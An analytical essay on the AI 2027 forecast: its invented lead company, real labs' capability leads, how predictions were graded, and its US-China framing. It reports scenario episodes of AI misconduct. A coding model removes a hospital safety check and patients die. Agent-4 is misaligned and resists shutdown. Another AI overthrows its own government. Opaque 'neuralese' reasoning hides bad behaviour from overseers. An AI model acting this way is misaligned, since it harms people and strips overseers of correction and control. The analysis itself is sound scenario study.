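Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised OpenBrain's lead soon after AI 2027 came out. His essay, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (MIRI, 2025), gives his own views, not the institute's. Harms was impressed by AI 2027 and agreed with much of its timeline, but he objected to "lumping everything into 'OpenBrain'". He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are notably different from one another and very close in the race.

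Harms objects that OpenBrain merges the traits of companies that behave differently, and that it has a clear lead over everyone else. A scenario could have either problem without the other; for example, it could portray three distinct companies and still put one of them far ahead.

Harms calls it "very wrong" to imagine a single leader with competitors at least three months behind. He thinks this would be wrong even if the companies were all alike, because the race between them is such a large part of the story. He expects rivals to be training their own versions of Agent-2 less than two months behind whoever is first, and no clear front-runner by August 2027. He objects much less to DeepCent, because he thinks China's government is more likely to bring its developers together.

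### How large the lead has been

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders from February 2024 to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks.

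The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* (2026) describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the race sound more even than it was. Epoch counts models, not companies, so the total rises even when a company replaces its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together held first place for 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead in April with o3 and kept it with o3-pro, GPT-5 and, in October, GPT-5 Pro.

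You can estimate the lead more directly by measuring how long another company took to beat each leading model. The table lists these times for several leading models, based on Epoch's scores and dates.

| Leading model | First model from another company to score higher | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
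| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind. Since o1, two of the actual delays have been just over three months and the rest have been shorter. Some of the scores are so close that the true order is uncertain.

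By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, Epoch AI scored it one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani (2026) reported. In a later version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again by 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty in either score. The best models from Google and Meta scored about six and seven points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and xAI's scored about twelve below. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those gaps equal roughly five, six and eleven months of progress.

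AI 2027 was therefore about right on how far behind the third and fourth American companies would be, but wrong about the second. The second company matters most for the decision about Agent-4, because a single close rival is enough to take the lead.

China was further behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. By the same conversion, the best Chinese model was still about seven months behind in June 2026. If OpenAI had paused then, Anthropic would have taken the lead, and China would still have been well behind unless it stole a better model. The best models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek were only about three months apart, so representing Chinese companies as a single DeepCent also hides a close race within China.

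The index is limited evidence about OpenBrain because it mostly covers released models, and OpenBrain doesn't release its best ones. For example, Epoch lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but gives it no score. A company could be well ahead with unreleased models, or seem ahead only because it releases its models sooner.

The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead in score over its rivals has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" business. Percentages of an index score are hard to interpret, but if he is right, one developer would find it harder to pull away by earning and spending more than the rest.

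### Why a small lead might grow

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gaps between companies to widen once AI does much of the research. Whoever has the best AI can then improve it fastest, and rivals can't use that AI if its owner keeps it secret.

A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose two companies are identical except that one is a month ahead, and that each company's speed depends only on how good its AI already is. The second company will then reach each level of AI exactly a month after the first, however fast they are both going. But when AI multiplies the pace of research by 25, as it does at OpenBrain in August 2027, that one-month lead amounts to about 25 months of progress at the old pace. The rival would still reach the leader's current level in a month.

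For the lead to grow in months, the leader also needs some other advantage, such as more computing power or better researchers. Harms expects rivals to benefit from the leader's work instead, through what he calls "slipstream effects". Researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets. He points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

A member of the AI 2027 team replied to Harms that the race had turned out closer than they had realised, which counted against this part of the scenario. They still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. They wrote that OpenAI had faltered and that a return to more normal conditions would give one company a lead of a couple of months within a few years. That lead would fit the delays in the table fairly well, but it is shorter than AI 2027 assumed.

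The reply added that the team does not lump the companies together in its wargames, or tabletop exercises. Turner and Kokotajlo value these exercises partly because each player follows the incentives of one role. A player running the second-placed company has a reason to look for a way past the leader, while AI 2027 could leave the trailing companies in the background.

### Three companies in place of one

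Steven Veld gave those rivals a much larger part in his January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project. OpenBrain is strongest at automated research and uses 3% of its computing power for safety. NeuroMorph leads on coding. One of its models removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, despite knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and later raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%.

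Elaris Labs, which spends 7%, cares most about its reputation for reliability. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Elaris tries this too, but finds it makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it goes back to models that reason in text. Text is less efficient, so Elaris falls further behind OpenBrain even though it has more computing power. OpenBrain's lead grows here because the companies make different choices, which a story with only one company could not show.

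Having several companies also changes what the government can do. When officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down while Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph, keeps working on its own model, Elara-3. The president then makes OpenBrain sell Elaris most of its computing power. The United States briefly falls behind China because a stolen copy of Agent-4 has secretly been helping DeepCent. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, by contrast, the company that built Agent-4 also has to build its replacement.

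Veld thinks a close race makes companies more afraid to slow down, but he gave this fear little weight in the plot. In AI 2027, OpenBrain spent only 3% of its computing power on alignment even with a comfortable lead, so competition could not push the figure much lower. He also expects competing companies to release powerful models sooner, since they need customers and investors. One benefit is that the public learns earlier what AI can do. In his story, the hospital deaths and rising unemployment make people take the warning about Agent-4 more seriously.

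Harms also thinks companies will have to keep releasing models to attract staff and investors, even if AI is doing much of their research. If Harms is right, a planner who relies on AI 2027 will worry too much about models that nobody outside the company has seen, and too little about accidents with models already on sale.

Competition also produces a wider variety of models. Veld reasons that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, but also that at least one builds a misaligned one. He isn't sure which would win.

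The two scenarios can't show how much difference the number of companies makes, because Veld also has Agent-4 resist shutdown, makes alignment slightly easier and gives the government better judgement. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

### Who owns the leader

Veld's companies differ in their technology and culture, but he writes little about who controls them. Control of a company affects who could stop an AI like Agent-4. In a comment on Turner and Kokotajlo's essay, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that every concrete scenario makes assumptions about who may decide and who can overrule them. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee makes the final decision, but a different kind of owner could change the story even if the AI and the evidence stayed the same.

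Suppose the leading developer is part of a large listed company, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. The head of the AI lab would have to persuade the parent's chief executive and board. Advertising profits could pay for a long pause that might ruin a company with only AI to sell. The parent could also reach far more people if it went ahead instead of pausing. Gyges argues that Google would deploy its models differently from OpenBrain, and it could add them to the search engine, email and phones that people already use. Harms expects Google to have a model as good as Agent-2 in May 2027, but to market it so badly that OpenAI gets most of the attention.

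A listed company would also find it harder to keep secrets. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require such a company to report a cyber-attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. In AI 2027, OpenBrain would face the question of whether to disclose the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, eight months before the memo about Agent-4 reaches the press. OpenBrain helps lead the stock market up in 2026, which suggests that it is listed, but its shareholders hardly figure in the plot.

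Suppose the leader is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They could more easily defend a decision to shut down Agent-4, even if it cost shareholders a fortune. But under Delaware law, which applies to the many American companies registered there, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so a member of the public who thought Agent-4 was dangerous could not use that law to make the directors shut it down.

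A planner can't learn much from a company's legal form alone. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, created a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can choose most of its directors. To predict a vote on Agent-4, a planner would have to know who chose the directors and what the directors believed about AI.

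If one founder controlled the leading developer, a board vote might not matter. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Meta is also publicly traded, so founder control and public ownership can overlap. A founder with that control could shut down Agent-4 quickly or keep it running against everyone's advice.

The founder might also want an AI that obeys only him. In the AI Futures Project's story about a chief executive who takes over the world, the AI is aligned to one person. A reader commenting on a post on the AI Futures Project blog asked whether this might be simpler than aligning it to something as complex as "western liberal democracy". A planner would then have to worry about an AI that follows its instructions perfectly as well as one that doesn't.

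A safeguard can work well at one company and badly at another. A rule that let safety researchers take their evidence straight to the directors could help at Alphabet or Anthropic, where the board could act on it. It would do much less at a company whose founder can dismiss the board. To protect against the founder, the government would need its own power to inspect the AI and stop its use.

Real names would remind readers of some of these differences without explanation. One reader of Veld's scenario suggested separate versions in which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and perhaps Meta each lead, because each company has behaved differently. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project blog asked whether a merger of two leading companies, "say google and anthropic", would break antitrust law. The same question applies to the merger of Elaris and NeuroMorph, which goes through within weeks.

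But a full set of real-name scenarios would soon become unmanageable. The reader who proposed one for each leader added that the details could depend on who came second, third and fourth, and five companies can finish in 120 different orders. CFG's method was more practical because it varied only a few conditions and encouraged policymakers to test their plans against several futures. A writer could do the same with ownership by telling the story of the Agent-4 vote three times, with a different kind of owner each time, without naming a real company.

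## Scoring predictions about a company that does not exist

A panel in the web edition of AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts the 2026 revenue of OpenBrain, an invented company, at $35 billion. OpenBrain will publish no accounts, so the prediction is neither true nor false until someone picks a real company to compare it with. Anyone who scores the forecast has to make that choice, but a planner can learn from OpenBrain without making it.

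A resolution rule specifies which real-world fact settles a prediction, ideally before anyone knows the fact. Citrini's memo needed no special rule for ServiceNow, because readers can look up ServiceNow's results. AI 2027 presents OpenBrain as the leading company but doesn't explain how to tell which real company that is.

### Three ways to choose the company

Under a fixed-company rule, the forecaster chooses one real company at publication and uses its figures to score every prediction. This is the easiest rule to apply, but it brings back the real name that the invented one was meant to avoid. It can also give a low score to a forecaster who was right about the industry but wrong about which company would do best.

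Under a current-leader rule, OpenBrain is whichever company leads on the date of the prediction. This is closest to how AI 2027 uses the name, but the scorer has to define "leads". The rule can also produce odd results when the lead changes. If a company earning $25 billion a year loses first place to one earning $15 billion, OpenBrain's revenue falls by $10 billion even if neither company's revenue has changed.

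Under a best-figure rule, the scorer compares each prediction with the highest figure from any company. OpenBrain's revenue might be compared with one company's, its valuation with another's and its test scores with a third's. The rule is convenient because the scorer never has to say which company leads, but it can make a forecast look much better than it was.

Suppose a scenario makes three predictions about OpenBrain, and each of four real companies has an independent 50% chance of fulfilling each one.

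| What the scorer asks | Calculation | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company chosen in advance fulfil all three? | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Did any one company fulfil all three? | 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ | 41% |
| Did at least one company fulfil each prediction? | (1 − 0.5⁴)³ | 82% |

The best-figure rule corresponds to the question in the bottom row. In half the cases where it gives a perfect score, no single real company has done everything OpenBrain did. The true difference would be smaller, because a company with better AI tends to earn more from it, so a real company's successes are not independent.

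The difference matters for AI 2027 because the plot depends on one company having three advantages at once. OpenBrain has the money to pay for computing power, the computing power to train the best AI, and the best AI to speed up its own research. If three companies each had one of these advantages, all the separate predictions could come true without any company being able to do what OpenBrain does.

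### How the authors graded AI 2027

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions from their scenario, AI 2027, on the AI Futures Project blog. They estimated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

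They did not state a resolution rule, but the figures they chose show what they did in practice.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Real figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI's, about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's, $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | Best score by any model, 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | Far behind |
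| Much larger training runs | Largest by any leading company, probably still OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Possibly behind, but very uncertain |

Annualised revenue, also called a run rate, is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Lifland and Kokotajlo used OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's test score. For computing power, they considered all the leading companies and estimated that none had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

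This mixture probably did little to improve AI 2027's score for 2025. OpenAI had the highest revenue of any AI developer that year, so a fixed-company rule that chose OpenAI would have given the same revenue figure. The test prediction would have missed whichever company was chosen, because even the best score had risen by only 2.5 percentage points instead of the expected 13.

The method of averaging mattered more. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category before combining the categories. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that they did not want computing power to count for so much, because they are less sure what AI a given amount of it will produce. This method gave 58–66%, whereas weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

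A mistake in an old graph made a similar difference. AI 2027 included a curve for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that erroneous curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the authors' forecasting model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

The hardest quantity to grade was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up a company's own software research, because nobody outside the companies can observe it directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave it a pace of only 17%, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. With the lower starting point, the real companies at the end of 2025 were about where Lifland and Kokotajlo had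 originally thought they were in early 2025. This comparison depended on what the two believed about real companies at both ends of the period, as well as on which company they chose.

They used the 65% figure to shift the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing those periods by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

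### When several companies can fulfil a prediction

For the predictions without numbers, the grading drew on even more companies. It matched AI 2027's "personal assistant" to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which books a trip on Expedia in its launch animation, and the coding agents to Anthropic's Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025. This is reasonable because both predictions were about AI agents in general, not about OpenBrain.

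Considering every company can also make a prediction harder to fulfil, because a prediction that something won't happen fails if it happens at any one of them. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, at least without a user's encouragement. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's behaviour would have been irrelevant if OpenBrain had meant only OpenAI.

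OpenBrain's models need resolution rules too. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that, on a graph from April 2025, Agent-1 can complete coding tasks that take a person between a week and a month. No released model could do that reliably, so the reader asked why the predictions about Agent-1 were graded as mostly correct. Another commenter assumed that Agent-1 was an internal OpenAI model. The grading compared Agent-1's training and behaviour with those of real models but did not first require a real model to be as capable as Agent-1.

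Some claims have no clear test, whichever company the scorer chooses. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Scorers can eventually check a company's revenue, but a model that seems honest may only be good at hiding its lies.

### The missing name

In its grading, the AI Futures Project also estimated the gap between the top American companies at 0–2 months, much shorter than the 3–9 months in AI 2027. A reader replied that no company seemed to be the overall leader any more, since each had its own strengths. The reader also complained that the project hadn't named the company it thought was in front, and asked how it could grade this prediction without doing so.

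One reply agreed with "most of your points" but discussed a different one, about AI systems that never stop learning. Another agreed that companies now seemed to release their best coding agents soon after building them, but neither reply named a leader.

The predicted size of the lead can be graded without knowing which real company the invented one represents. If every plausible leader was less than three months ahead, AI 2027 was wrong about the lead. The missing name is a bigger problem for predictions about what the leader has. Lifland and Kokotajlo planned to keep watching whether "the leading company" reached AI 2027's figures for 2026, but if different companies lead in different areas, checking whichever company currently leads gives no single answer.

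The choice of company mattered more in the next round. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 test predictions, including the very low result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The project also left out DeepCent's computing power, which it interpreted as the largest Chinese company's, because it had too little data.

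The August post also uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate coding. It counts the revenue of the "leading AI model developer", a term that excludes Nvidia. But it bases its growth rate on Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The authors expect this growth to slow and use a typical rate of five to seven times a year.

Anthropic also supplies much of the evidence about uplift. In its staff surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The authors think employees probably exaggerate, and the surveys are not quite comparable because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. But the authors could use these figures because Anthropic published them. If they had chosen OpenAI as the invented company's real counterpart in April 2025, they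 would have needed a similar survey from OpenAI. In practice, forecasters may score an invented company against whichever real company publishes the relevant data.

Even people who worked on AI 2027's forecasts changed their view of which company was leading. In an October 2025 article, FutureSearch again called OpenAI "the leading contender" to be the company in the story. In FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026), the author claims to have predicted in January that Anthropic would become the top lab of 2026.

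A scorer who chooses the company after the event can easily find a match. FutureSearch compares OpenBrain's growing work for the US Department of Defense with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025. But OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts of up to the same value that summer, so the parallel doesn't single out Anthropic as the match for OpenBrain. AI 2027 also places the growth in OpenBrain's defense work in late 2026, more than a year after the contract. FutureSearch sees many parallels between the story and real events, but admits it can't measure how many of the details were right.

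### A prediction market that had to define OpenBrain

People who bet on a prediction need to agree in advance what would make it true. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), a small betting market that uses play money, defines OpenBrain as the leading AI company in the United States "in that point in time". This current-leader rule is clearer than anything in the grading.

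The market gave these chances around the start of 2026.

| Prediction | Chance | How the creator will decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 exceeds $45 billion | 70% | The leading US company's total revenue for the calendar year |
| The public takes AI more seriously | 65% | People stop expecting the hype to pass and see AI as the next big thing |
| AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | 48% | A consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer |
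| By the end of 2025, a public model has used 10²⁷ operations in training | 28% | Evidence gathered by the creator and traders |
| China's government nationalises AI research | 9% | No detailed rule |

The creator refused to add questions that nobody could settle, such as whether OpenAI had a secret Agent-1 helping with its research. In that example they wrote "OpenAI" rather than "OpenBrain", even though they had defined OpenBrain as whichever company leads.

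In July 2025, a trader asked what would happen if the leading AI company was a division of a much larger one. The creator answered that if Google won the AI race, only revenue from its AI services, such as Google AI Pro subscriptions, would count. Without this rule, Google's advertising revenue alone would be several times the predicted amount.

The rule would still be hard to apply. The creator planned to use "internal revenue reports", which outsiders don't normally see. Google also uses AI to improve its search engine, and it isn't obvious how much of its search advertising revenue should count as AI revenue.

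According to a summary of the creator's comments on Manifold, those revenue reports would also be used to identify the leader. That would make the current-leader rule much more generous, because the company with the highest revenue would automatically count as OpenBrain on a question about revenue, just as it would under a best-figure rule. The creator didn't clearly say this in the original reply, so the summary may overstate it.

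In October 2025, after asking Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the creator decided that "annual revenue" meant everything the company earned from January to December 2026. All three chatbots agreed. When a company is growing fast, this total can be much lower than its annualised revenue at the end of the year. In their grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading company's annualised revenue in AI 2027 at $18 billion for 2025 and $55 billion for 2026. If it grew at a steady rate between those figures, it would earn only about $33 billion during 2026. This is close to the $35 billion in AI 2027's panel, so the panel and the grading describe almost the same growth using different measures.

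The market's threshold is harder to explain. Its creator reread AI 2027 in October 2025 and quoted the projection for 2026 as $45 billion. A later version of the web edition gives $35 billion. If the leading company earned $40 billion in 2026, it would beat the $35 billion projection, but traders who bet on AI 2027 would lose.

Even a prediction that doesn't depend on the choice of company can be hard to settle. The question about training had a deadline at the end of 2025, but traders still put the chance at 28% after the year had ended. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use, and the question's creator was asking traders for evidence.

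### One prediction under each rule

OpenBrain's valuation is a better test than its 2026 revenue, because the year isn't over. In AI 2027, the company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. Lifland gave this figure in an exchange beneath a post on the blog Second Thoughts about whether the scenario was coming true.

The post had drawn on the February grading, and both authors replied that things had changed since then. Kokotajlo wrote that the leading companies' revenue was now higher than AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland added that valuation, which they had scored at a pace of 44%, was "about on trend". A reader questioned this, since the available estimates put OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at about $388 billion.

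The table compares the two companies using figures from around April 2026. The revenue figures come from *The OpenAI Trajectory* (2026), an unsigned blog post, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them. The comparison of their AI uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI still led that month.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue (unaudited) | About $25 billion | About $30 billion |
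| Valuation (set by investors or estimated, not audited) | $852 billion | About $388 billion |
| Capabilities Index | Ahead | Behind |

The next table scores the $1 trillion prediction.

| Resolution rule | Company chosen | Share of $1 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed company, if the forecaster chose OpenAI in April 2025 | OpenAI | 85% |
| Current leader, judged by the Capabilities Index | OpenAI | 85% |
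| Current leader, judged by annualised revenue | Anthropic | 39% |
| Best figure among companies that mainly develop AI | OpenAI | 85% |

The prediction narrowly fails under three of these rules and fails badly when the leader is chosen by revenue. One version of the current-leader rule gives a result closer to that of the fixed-company rule than to that of the other version, so "the leading company" needs a more precise definition.

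These percentages differ from the pace used in the grading. If OpenBrain's valuation grew steadily from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, it would have passed $852 billion around early February. OpenAI reached that valuation in a March funding round, only a month or two late, which supports Lifland's view. Anthropic's $388 billion was below the $500 billion that AI 2027 forecast for June 2025, which would put Anthropic at least ten months behind.

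The result depends on the source of the valuation as well as the choice of company. In the exchange on Second Thoughts, a reply pointed out that both companies had risen slightly above $1 trillion on secondary markets, where investors trade stakes in private companies outside official funding rounds. At those prices, the prediction is correct for either company. The reader preferred official valuations and expected neither company to reach $1 trillion before the end of June. Lifland trusted the market prices more and mentioned reports that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion.

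A resolution rule also can't settle a prediction if people disagree about what the prediction was. Lifland found a valuation of $3 trillion for December 2026 in AI 2027, but the reader remembered that the February grading had given $2.5 trillion.

The best-figure rule can produce an OpenBrain that matches no real company. This doesn't happen when a scorer looks only at valuation, where OpenAI would also be the choice under most of the other rules, but it does when the scorer adds revenue. If OpenBrain's annualised revenue grew at a steady rate between the grading's figures of $18 billion and $55 billion, it would be about $26 billion at the end of April. Anthropic's revenue was above that and OpenAI's was just below it, though OpenAI's gap is too small to mean much with unaudited figures. A scorer using the best figures would therefore describe an OpenBrain with Anthropic's $30 billion in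 revenue, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and the best AI, even though Anthropic's valuation was less than half of OpenAI's.

Large listed companies make the rule even more generous. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already worth more than $1 trillion when AI 2027 came out, so if Alphabet counts as an AI company, the prediction for April 2026 was already true. The Manifold creator's solution for revenue was to count only AI services. That doesn't work for valuation, because Google DeepMind has no share price of its own.

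Kokotajlo and colleagues could have avoided most of these disputes without naming a company. They could have defined OpenBrain as the American developer that a panel of outside experts judged to have the most capable AI on the date in question, and its valuation as the price in its latest completed funding round. They would have needed a panel because Epoch's index did not exist in April 2025. They would also have needed a separate rule if the panel chose Google.

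## Real and invented countries

Readers can tell which country AI 2027 means by "China" without a resolution rule. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out one company among several, but they don't explain why they kept the United States and China. The same reasoning probably explains both choices, because in April 2025 several companies could plausibly have led the race to superhuman AI, but only two countries could. By August 2027 in the story, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, which leaves 20% for everyone else. Naming the two countries therefore makes the story only slightly less probable, as does naming Nvidia.

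### What the plot takes from real countries

The story also depends on facts about these two countries that would be hard to transfer to invented ones, most clearly their access to computer chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that China's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026. They expect Chinese factories to supply about 800,000 of the extra 1.5 million, smugglers 450,000 and legal imports 250,000. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on what American export rules forbid and how well officials enforce them. China's leaders then see their researchers falling behind and decide to steal OpenBrain's model. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it still has too few chips.

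Most of the chips that American AI companies use come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In the scenario, some Chinese leaders propose a blockade or an invasion of the island in mid-2026. After the theft of Agent-2, the United States and China both move forces around Taiwan.

The two governments also have different powers over their companies. The General Secretary can order Chinese developers to combine their work under DeepCent. The American president has the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. White House officials plan to use it to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because these institutions are too slow, too divided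 or too deferential to the president, and know too little about what is happening.

If a writer renamed the countries Norland and Sudland, readers would soon recognise them anyway. Norland would still need a ban on chip exports, a divided legislature and an old emergency law, and Sudland would still need a claim to the island where Norland gets its chips. Brutger and colleagues could set their survey story in the invented country of Malaguay because the country had to provide little more than a place for a laboratory.

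### China as the thief

Unfair attribution can harm a real country as much as a real company. In AI 2027, China is the rival and commits the story's most important crime. The United States also behaves aggressively, as the table shows.

| Date in the story | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Steals Agent-2 | Launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage |
| August 2027 | Seeks an arms control treaty, while hawks urge action against Taiwan | Shows no interest in a treaty, tightens export rules and plans for possible attacks on Chinese data centres |
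| October 2027 | Joins other countries in demanding a pause, while its propaganda bots stir up American anger about AI | Puts officials on the committee that will decide what to do with Agent-4 |

Some parts of the story about Chinese theft have stronger evidence than others. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. The case makes it plausible that someone will steal secrets for China's benefit, but it isn't evidence that Chinese spies have been inside the leading AI company for years. The theft of Agent-2 is more speculative. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine thieves copying about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers and finishing in under two hours.

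China's place in the race explains much of its behaviour, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from stealing. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late. If China were ahead, American spies would have the same motive. A reader who misses this could attribute the theft to something inherent in China.

That conclusion could hurt people who have nothing to do with either government. Because OpenBrain is invented, its story doesn't cast suspicion on the employees of any one company, but naming China could bring suspicion on Chinese engineers in every American AI company. The scenario also works against this suspicion, because the spy who still sends secrets to Beijing after OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some of its foreign staff isn't a Chinese national.

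### Whether only American AI can be safe

SE Gyges, the critic who thinks OpenBrain is really OpenAI, also complains that in AI 2027 "Chinese AI is always unaligned and only American AI might be aligned". Both endings fit this description.

| | Chinese AI is aligned | Chinese AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI is aligned** | Not shown | Slowdown ending |
| **American AI is misaligned** | Not shown | Race ending |

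Gyges argues that the story makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. If only the United States can build an AI that does what people want, anyone who cares about safety should want the United States to win. Gyges also doubts that the winner's nationality is unimportant when most of the story is about an arms race.

S.K., the commenter who defended AI 2027 against Gyges, replied that China refuses to slow down in both endings, so the American committee's vote decides which ending occurs. S.K. also described one of the missing cases, in which China slows down and aligns its AI but the United States does not. The American AI would then either destroy the world or "just sell Earth to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, the lesson is that any country that races recklessly loses.

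Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute misalignment to training methods and haste, which fits S.K.'s explanation. Nothing in their account of Agent-4 depends on where its developers live.

But this doesn't explain why only the American company corrects its mistake. The most likely reason is again China's position. OpenBrain can start over with safer models because it has more computing power and can get still more from its rivals, while DeepCent is behind and has no spare computing power. If the two countries changed places, then by the same reasoning China would have the better chance of building a safe AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have made this clearer with a short third ending in which Chinese officials are the ones who stop.

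The slowdown ending also treats the two governments differently. Around 2030, China's AI betrays the country's leaders and helps overthrow them in a bloodless coup, followed by elections. The American committee keeps its power. Some American readers will welcome the elections, but a Chinese official could easily read the ending as a warning that an agreement with the United States would bring down the Chinese government.

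### What JD Vance took from AI 2027

Gyges's main evidence that readers learn the wrong lesson is an interview Vice President JD Vance gave to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, who had recently been a guest on Douthat's podcast.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as a reason it might not. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges concluded that if AI 2027 was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had failed completely.

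A commenter in the same discussion called this uncharitable. American officials had seen China as their main technological rival for more than a decade, so the commenter thought it was a big achievement that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause at once. Gyges replied that if officials have to choose between pausing and beating China, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100".

The interview is weak evidence for either side. Vance didn't say that AI 2027 had given him his view of China, and Douthat's question had already brought up the arms race. Vance had also expressed similar views at a summit in Paris in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and he warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. So AI 2027 can't have created his fear of losing to China, though it might have strengthened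 it. It could also be why he took the question about losing control seriously, but he didn't say so.

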